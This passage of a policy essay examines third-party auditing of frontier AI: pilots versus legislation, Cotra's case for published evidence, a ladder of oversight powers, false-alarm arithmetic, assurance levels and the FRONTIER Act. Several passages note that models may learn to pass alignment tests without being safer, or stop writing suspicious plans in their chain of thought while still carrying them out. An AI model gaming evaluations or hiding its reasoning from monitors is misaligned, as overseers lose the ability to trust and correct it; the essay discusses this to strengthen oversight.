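A failure also counts against the auditors only if they caused it, and not if, say, files arrived late. A body can also fail a hard trial for reasons that would rarely matter in practice, such as missing a fault that no real company could have hidden so well. So the asymmetry is strongest for simple failures under easy conditions, like New York's misrouted calls.

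Tests of models have the same asymmetry. If a model carries out a dangerous task, the evaluators know it can. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that evaluators also tend to assume the danger is absent if they can't get the model to do the task. They may not have found the right prompt.

This affects who should bear the burden of proof. The forum post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* complains that evaluators start by assuming companies may continue until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. It argues that companies should instead have to prove safety beyond a shadow of doubt. That standard would probably stop all frontier development, which may be the intention. But letting companies go ahead whenever testers find nothing is a real weakness, because the decision then relies on a pass, which is less informative than a fail.

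### Legislate now or test first?

If passing an easy trial is weak evidence of how an institution will perform when stakes are high, governments might want harder trials before they legislate. But the hardest trials require legal powers, and a long series of pilots can become a reason never to legislate. People disagree about which of these problems is worse.

Several groups want binding duties soon. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls AI auditors a critical safeguard and compares them to financial accounting firms. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Mingyan (Iris) Liu accepts voluntary schemes as a first layer, since governments can write them quickly and companies that help to write rules have less reason to fight them. But Liu warns that leaving voluntary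 schemes in place indefinitely would produce a decade of unenforceable promises. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue against delaying regulation until there is more evidence of harm.

OpenAI's pilots show how a trial can take the place of a stronger promise. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's announcement presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Sam Altman's stronger pledge of employee-like access. He suspects that the company is backing away from that pledge. The omission may have an innocent explanation, and the pilots may lead to wider access, but no law requires OpenAI to provide it.

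California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026 California added a registry of evaluators and standards for the organisations that verify AI systems.

Illinois also requires audits, and the other side objects to them. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, presents the case that the statute relies on "a profession that does not exist". The venture capitalist Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants governments to wait until they know what additional risk AI creates. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that policymakers shouldn't act on speculative estimates of future risks. Casado, Narayanan and Kapoor are asking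 for evidence about AI's dangers, not for trials of auditors, but a government that accepted their view would have good reason to run trials first.

The best argument for waiting is that early rules can entrench bad methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that most AI risk management standards predate frontier models and cover narrower systems, and there is no stable scientific consensus to replace them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls third-party assessment of frontier models "relatively nascent". If a law required today's tests, companies would hire staff to pass them and auditors would build businesses on them, giving both reasons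 to resist better tests. Meanwhile, a certificate from a poor audit might persuade people to trust a dangerous system.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly lawmakers fix a bad rule. Suppose a serious fault occurs every month for five years, an untested audit regime catches 30% of these faults, and a properly tested one would catch 60%.

| Choice | Faults caught, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Legislate now, fix the rules after one year | 32 |
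| Legislate now, fix the rules after three years | 25 |
| Legislate now, never fix the rules | 18 |
| Run an 18-month pilot, then legislate | 25 |
| Run an 18-month pilot, with a 50% chance of legislating afterwards | 13 on average |

With these numbers, legislating now is better if lawmakers correct their mistakes within three years. But the EU took seven years after PIP's exposure to adopt rules requiring unannounced visits. It changed the dates in its AI Act about six months after the Commission proposed it, but that change postponed duties.

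The last row is the strongest argument for legislating first. If the pilot has only an even chance of leading to a law, waiting is worse than adopting a mediocre rule and never improving it. Supporters of trials would reply that the table counts a poor audit as better than none. If bad certificates make companies and the public less careful, new faults would offset some of the 18 caught under the unrevised rule.

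Much of the conflict disappears if a law compels access and leaves the testing methods open. Lawmakers don't need a settled science of AI risk to require developers to report incidents, keep records, admit examiners and take part in trials. A duty to take part would also bring in companies that wouldn't volunteer for pilots. Requiring a company to pass a specific test is riskier, because nobody yet knows whether passing means much.

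Results in Illinois may give both sides reason to change their minds. If its auditors miss most planted faults and lawmakers leave the rules alone for years, people who wanted the law immediately should concede that they underestimated the danger of locking in bad methods. If the auditors improve because the law created paying work for them, the objection that the profession doesn't exist yet will look much weaker. Supporters of trials should also reconsider if voluntary pilots keep ending without a binding duty, or if the companies with the worst records never join.

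### Cotra's case for open evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who ran METR's four-company assessment, argued in September 2026 that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. This objection applies to both voluntary and compulsory audits.

A company might report that its model scores well on tests of alignment. An auditor could rerun the tests, get the same scores and certify the claim. But the company's training might have taught the model to do well on those tests without making it any safer, and Cotra writes that it is hard for outsiders to tell whether this has happened. The audit would be accurate but leave the risk as uncertain as before. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, so verifying every existing claim would still leave some of those questions unanswered.

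Cotra expects that the industry will eventually need shared standards, enforced uniformly and across borders. But people first need to know how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. So investigators should behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses, looking for creative ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

Cotra sees three benefits in publishing. Companies would learn from one another, which is hard now because social and legal obstacles limit what they can share privately with competitors, and their public reports are usually too vague to copy from. Outside scientists could join in, and they would have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

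Being able to judge the evaluators solves much of the transfer problem. If METR publishes its evidence, readers can check the reasoning in the high-stakes report itself, instead of guessing from an earlier pilot whether its staff will hold up under pressure. Other people can also do the analysis. Shlegeris's *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence, and suggests that the two may need very different skills. A team that is good at getting records out of a company may not be the best at interpreting them.

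*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* similarly argues that companies should focus on publishing reports that compile the evidence on current risks and discuss the biggest problems with their processes, rather than documents that argue the company is safe.

The main difficulty is that companies are most reluctant to publish the most important evidence, as Anthropic's redactions in November showed. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts and code. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a much more radical plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under this plan, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly, and AI researchers could see nearly everything that any one of them could see. That would remove the problem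 of redactions, but it requires a treaty that nobody has negotiated.

Even if an investigation published tomorrow convinced most scientists that a model was unsafe, someone would still need the legal power to withdraw it, and legislators can't create that power quickly. That is a good reason to work on legal powers and evidence at the same time, even if Cotra is right that certifying companies' current claims would achieve little.

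Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) offers the most direct test of Cotra's view that verification is premature. It argues that developers can't safely continue unless they can confidently make the four claims about subversion that Apollo's team is now examining at OpenAI. If outside scientists read the team's reports and largely agree on which claims held up, verification is less premature than Cotra thinks. If they reach opposite conclusions, Cotra is probably right.

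A second team would strengthen the test. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and others in the field, asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations and to let them say publicly where their conclusions differ. OpenAI has four assessors but has mostly given them different questions. It could ask two of them to judge the same claim separately.

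## What should an oversight body have to show before it is given more authority?

Before an oversight body gains a new power, it should measure how often it makes the mistake that would be most harmful if it had that power. Bad advice does little harm if the company can ignore it, but a mistaken order to halt a release could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. So a good record as an adviser is not enough to justify giving the body power to halt releases.

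### A ladder of powers

| Power | Error that does the harm | Evidence a trial should supply |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | Wrong reassurance, which the company then quotes | Two teams reach similar conclusions from the same records |
| To publish | A false finding that readers can't check, or a leaked secret | Back-checks of published findings, and a count of corrections |
| To demand access | A leak, or weeks of wasted staff time | Security tests, and the share of requested records the body used |
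| To require fixes | A fix that hides the fault or creates a new one | Retests some weeks later, by people who did not order the fix |
| To halt a release or training run | Stopping a safe model, or letting a dangerous one through | Sensitivity, false alarm rate, time to a decision and cost of delay |

Mistaken fixes are easy to overlook. Suppose an auditor finds suspicious plans in a model's chain of thought and orders the developer to train them away. The model may stop writing the plans down but keep carrying them out. If the auditor retested only for suspicious thoughts, the fix would appear to have worked, so the retest has to cover what the model does.

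Lawmakers can reasonably require less evidence before giving a body access to records than before giving it other legal powers, because it can't measure its error rates without records. To get access, it should mainly have to show that it can keep secrets. A body should find and fix problems like METR's two security incidents in 2026 before it has a legal right to every developer's files.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, contains much of this ladder. Large developers would have to publish their safety procedures. Those with revenue above $5 billion and more than $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to open their records to a licensed verifier and respond to the fixes it recommends. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic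 risk, such as a cyberattack causing over $1 billion of damage. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill still in committee in September.

The bill places more duties on larger developers, but it does not tie the overseer's powers to the overseer's record. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no accuracy test that the Commerce Department must pass before it can halt a model. The secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before making a formal finding of danger, but could skip it if the secretary had not already published relevant methods.

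### How many alarms would be real?

Most alarms can be false even when an audit is fairly accurate. In a made-up example, 5% of 1,000 releases are dangerous, and the audit has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It catches 40 of the 50 dangerous releases and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe ones, so only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are real.

Halting all 135 releases can still be the right policy. Suppose each halt costs $200 million in delay, and halting a dangerous release prevents $2 billion of harm. The halts cost $27 billion in total and prevent $80 billion of harm. If halting a dangerous release prevents only $500 million of harm, the same halts prevent $20 billion in total and aren't worth it.

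In general, a halt is worth it when

share of alarms that are real × harm prevented > cost of the halt

Here the harm has to be at least 3.4 times the cost of a halt, or $675 million. The threshold doubles if halts prevent only half the harm, perhaps because companies can't fix what the auditors found.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Harm needed, as a multiple of the cost of a halt |
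|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 95 | 30% | 3.4 |
| Sensitivity is 40% | 20 | 95 | 17% | 5.8 |
| False alarm rate is 30% | 40 | 285 | 12% | 8.1 |
| Only 1% of releases are dangerous | 8 | 99 | 7% | 13.4 |
| The auditor flags every release | 50 | 950 | 5% | 20 |

The last row shows why measuring sensitivity alone isn't enough. An auditor who flags everything has perfect sensitivity, just as one who flags nothing never raises a false alarm. Before the body is given the power to stop anything, a trial has to measure both its sensitivity, using seeded faults, and its false alarm rate, using sound cases.

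Measuring the false alarm rate takes more cases than organisers might expect, because most releases are safe and even a small error in the estimate can mean many more wrong halts than expected. If auditors wrongly flag two of 20 sound cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, at 95% confidence. With the other numbers unchanged, the share of alarms that are real could be between 12% and 77%. With 20 false alarms in 200 sound cases, the range for that share narrows to between 22% and 40%. Old releases that have been in use for a year without serious trouble could supply many of these cases cheaply, though some may contain undiscovered faults, and auditors may find newer models harder to judge.

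A second audit would remove many of the false alarms. If an independent team with the same error rates rechecks all 135 flagged releases, it confirms 32 of the real alarms and about ten of the false ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms are real. But it also clears eight dangerous releases that the first team had caught. A sensible compromise is to hold each flagged release for a week or two, and to require the second team's agreement for a longer halt if the possible harm is moderate. If the possible harm is enormous, the first team's alarm may be enough to justify the longer halt.

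Nobody knows what share of releases are dangerous, and a trial can't measure it because the organisers choose how many faults to plant. The body should therefore publish its calculation of whether a halt is worthwhile for several plausible shares. If a halt is worthwhile at both 1% and 5%, uncertainty about the share within that range doesn't matter much.

The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could pass this test even when a delay would be worth its cost. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits but has a 30% chance of doing $50 billion of harm. The benefits exceed the expected harm of $15 billion, so the model could pass, even if a month's delay costing $200 million would let the company remove the danger.

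### What today's audits can assure

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that describe how much confidence an audit can support. The costs below are their very uncertain estimates. They dated the top two levels on the assumption that large investments would begin soon after January 2026.

| Level | Time | Access | What it would still miss | Cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
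| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside, plus a little internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already available |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the workings of key systems, safety documents, decision records and staff in several departments | Long-running concealment, and problems in systems nobody sampled | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
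| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independently chosen teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

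In January, Brundage and colleagues described the first level as the peak of current practice. By their criteria, most trials since then fall at the first level or between the first and second. METR's four-company assessment lasted a month and covered internal models, which is more than the first level requires, but each company could withdraw. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI fit the first level. Apollo Research will spend four months there, long enough for the second, but OpenAI chooses which of its staff Apollo may question freely. METR's six staff at Anthropic have the strongest case for meeting the second level if they stay into 2027.

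None of these trials reaches the third level. Accenture's five-year deal with Anthropic is long enough, but Anthropic pays for it, and the third level requires someone other than the audited company to pay. METR does not take Anthropic's money, but it has no authority to examine whatever it likes.

Lower-level audits also risk what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which a finding is correct for the part examined but wrong for the company as a whole. An auditor might be right that a company's public chatbot is well controlled, even though an internal version with more permissions is not. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one no longer holds, for example after the company changes a filter or adds a tool.

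Finding a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than failing to find one, so halting a model requires a lower level of assurance than clearing it. A government could therefore let a first-level audit trigger a short halt long before it accepted one as proof of safety.

### Licensing private verifiers

Governments may not have enough experts to do all this auditing themselves. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of employees. They propose that public bodies run the most safety-critical model tests, and that private firms do most governance and security audits under public oversight.

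In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield proposed a larger private role in regulation. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators. Each AI company would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they protect the public, because the government would check that they all achieve the required outcomes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

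In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark argue against leaving the details of AI regulation to standards bodies. One international standard for managing AI requires a company to set objectives such as fairness, but lets the company decide what fairness means and how to measure it. Most of the experts who write such standards work for the companies that will use them. Hadfield and Clark argue that this arrangement was acceptable for screw threads and steam boilers because everyone agrees that boilers shouldn't explode. People disagree about what makes an AI system fair, so Hadfield and Clark want an elected government to be responsible for the answer.

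Their plan works only if the government can measure what the private regulators achieve. If it can't, a company will tend to choose the cheapest or most lenient regulator, as Gujarat's factories did. The same problem weakens the case that *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, makes for an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. It argues that the government should license private verifiers instead of funding its own tests because adequate tests don't exist yet. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) adds that private organisations are "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. But if nobody knows how to test a model adequately, officials will also struggle to tell which verifiers deserve a licence.

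DLA Piper (2026) reported in July that Illinois had the only US AI law requiring third-party audits, while Virginia had ordered a study of whether a system of independent verification organisations would work. Under a bill introduced in the Ohio Legislature, an applicant for a licence would submit a plan to the attorney general. The FRONTIER Act also relies on a plan, covering the applicant's methods, staff and subcontractors, along with evidence of independence from the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests protecting that independence by, for example, making staff sell their shares in AI companies and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

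A verifier can write an excellent plan, as TÜV Rheinland probably could have, and still miss faults. A government could instead test what the verifier catches by giving it a provisional licence to check a single developer. During the first year, the government would plant ten faults among sound cases, and the verifier would have to find at least seven, with few false alarms, before taking on more clients. A verifier that catches 80% of faults on average would miss this target about 12% of the time, and one that catches 40% would reach it about 5% of the time.

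After that, officials would need a way to recheck ordinary work. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. If officials ordered some of these assessments at random and assigned them to a different verifier, they would have a back-check like Gujarat's. Under the bill, the government and the developer would also receive each report at the same time, so the developer could not get criticisms removed before the government saw them.

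Under the bill, the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if, among other reasons, the verifier lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence after a failure if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Fathom, a supporter of the bill, praises it for tying licences to how well a verifier's work holds up in practice.

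That exception is fair, but it gives verifiers a reason to report every conceivable problem, since they could lose their licence for missing one and the listed grounds for revocation don't include raising too many false alarms. Developers would discourage this by avoiding verifiers that flagged a lot. Nobody can predict which pressure would be stronger, so the government should publish each verifier's results on both planted faults and sound cases.

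The threat of losing a licence also has to be the main deterrent to poor auditing, because the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they were guilty of wilful misconduct. The threat is credible only if another verifier can take over. If two verifiers each audit three developers, revoking one licence leaves half the industry without an auditor, and officials will be tempted to overlook poor work. Officials need milder penalties, such as a ban on new clients, and at least one other verifier with spare capacity.

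### Keeping authority provisional

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one in the earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for only three years. An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide but doesn't give them evidence for the decision, so the law should also require an independent evaluation some months before that date.

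The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also expire. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, much like a stage gate for the company. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the federal government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. That would stop the government from citing such a risk to repeat what it did in June, when it used export controls against Anthropic with no such timetable.

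Appeals matter a lot if most alarms are false. A developer could request a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The government would have to show that the evidence supported the order. But the secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would also judge the appeal. In most cases, the developer couldn't go to court until there was a final order. In the invented example, a wrongful halt of 45 days would cost $300 million before a judge saw the case. A hearing officer from outside the department would reduce this risk without slowing an urgent order.

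A review clause requires someone to re-examine a law at fixed intervals, and its usefulness depends largely on what the reviewer must examine. A bill in the New York State Senate would require a state office to check its rules for verifiers every year, including for gaps found in practice. The version of SB 813 described by the California Legislature would require each verifier to report annually, starting no sooner than a year after the state designates it. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers, but would not specifically require it to measure how many faults verifiers catch.

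Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review every two years how much computing power makes a model a frontier model, but they could only raise the threshold. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, officials could not extend the law to cover them.

Experimental legislation goes further than a review clause by making the law itself a trial. It applies a new rule to a limited group for a limited time and requires an evaluation before the rule can be extended. France's constitution has explicitly allowed such laws since 2003.

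An experimental law on AI might give an oversight body full access for two years but no power to halt anything. Before each release, the body would write down whether it would have halted the model and seal the decision with an outside office, which would later compare the decisions with what happened. The comparison would help identify false alarms, since a body that would have halted 12 of 30 releases, none of which caused trouble in the following year, is probably too cautious. The body would still need planted cases to test how well it catches dangerous models, because if 5% of releases are dangerous, 30 releases would include only one or two of them on average.

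Sealed decisions also have no consequences for anyone, so they can't show how the body would behave under pressure from an angry company. A second stage could allow real holds of up to 14 days on half of all releases, chosen by lottery, with sealed decisions on the rest. If the body flagged far fewer releases when the hold was real, pressure would be a likely explanation. The second stage would need an emergency exception, so that the body could hold a plainly dangerous model even if the lottery had assigned it a sealed decision.

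### Can opponents starve a provisional body?

The main objection to all these devices is that they help people who want no oversight. An opponent can cut a body's budget, wait for it to fail its trial, and then cite the failure as a reason to let its powers lapse. With a sunset clause, the opponent may only need to block renewal rather than win a vote. If a power lasts two years, a company could spend 18 months of that time arguing about access. A body can also be left short of resources without any plot. When New York's hiring law passed, the department that had to enforce it received no new resources.

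A body that exists only by a minister's decision is even more exposed, as the US AI Safety Institute's change of direction in 2025 showed. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee has since backed a bill to write the institute, now called CAISI, into law and authorise its funding. If the bill passes, Congress will still have to provide the money each year.

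The best reply is that a statute could permanently establish the body, its right to records and its duty to publish, and put time limits only on stronger powers. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees, which would make it harder for one budget committee to underfund the body. The law could also set a minimum budget for the trial. If the money or the records didn't arrive, the trial would be void and have to be repeated, and the body would keep its existing powers in the meantime.

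These protections make it harder to abolish an oversight body quietly, though neither they nor permanent powers would stop a legislature determined to do it. Lawmakers can also choose whether the power to halt models expires or only each individual halt does. If the power expires, the public may lose its protection just as models become more dangerous. If only each halt expires, as in the FRONTIER Act, a wrongly halted company gets its model back within weeks or months, and opponents have to win a vote to end the power itself.
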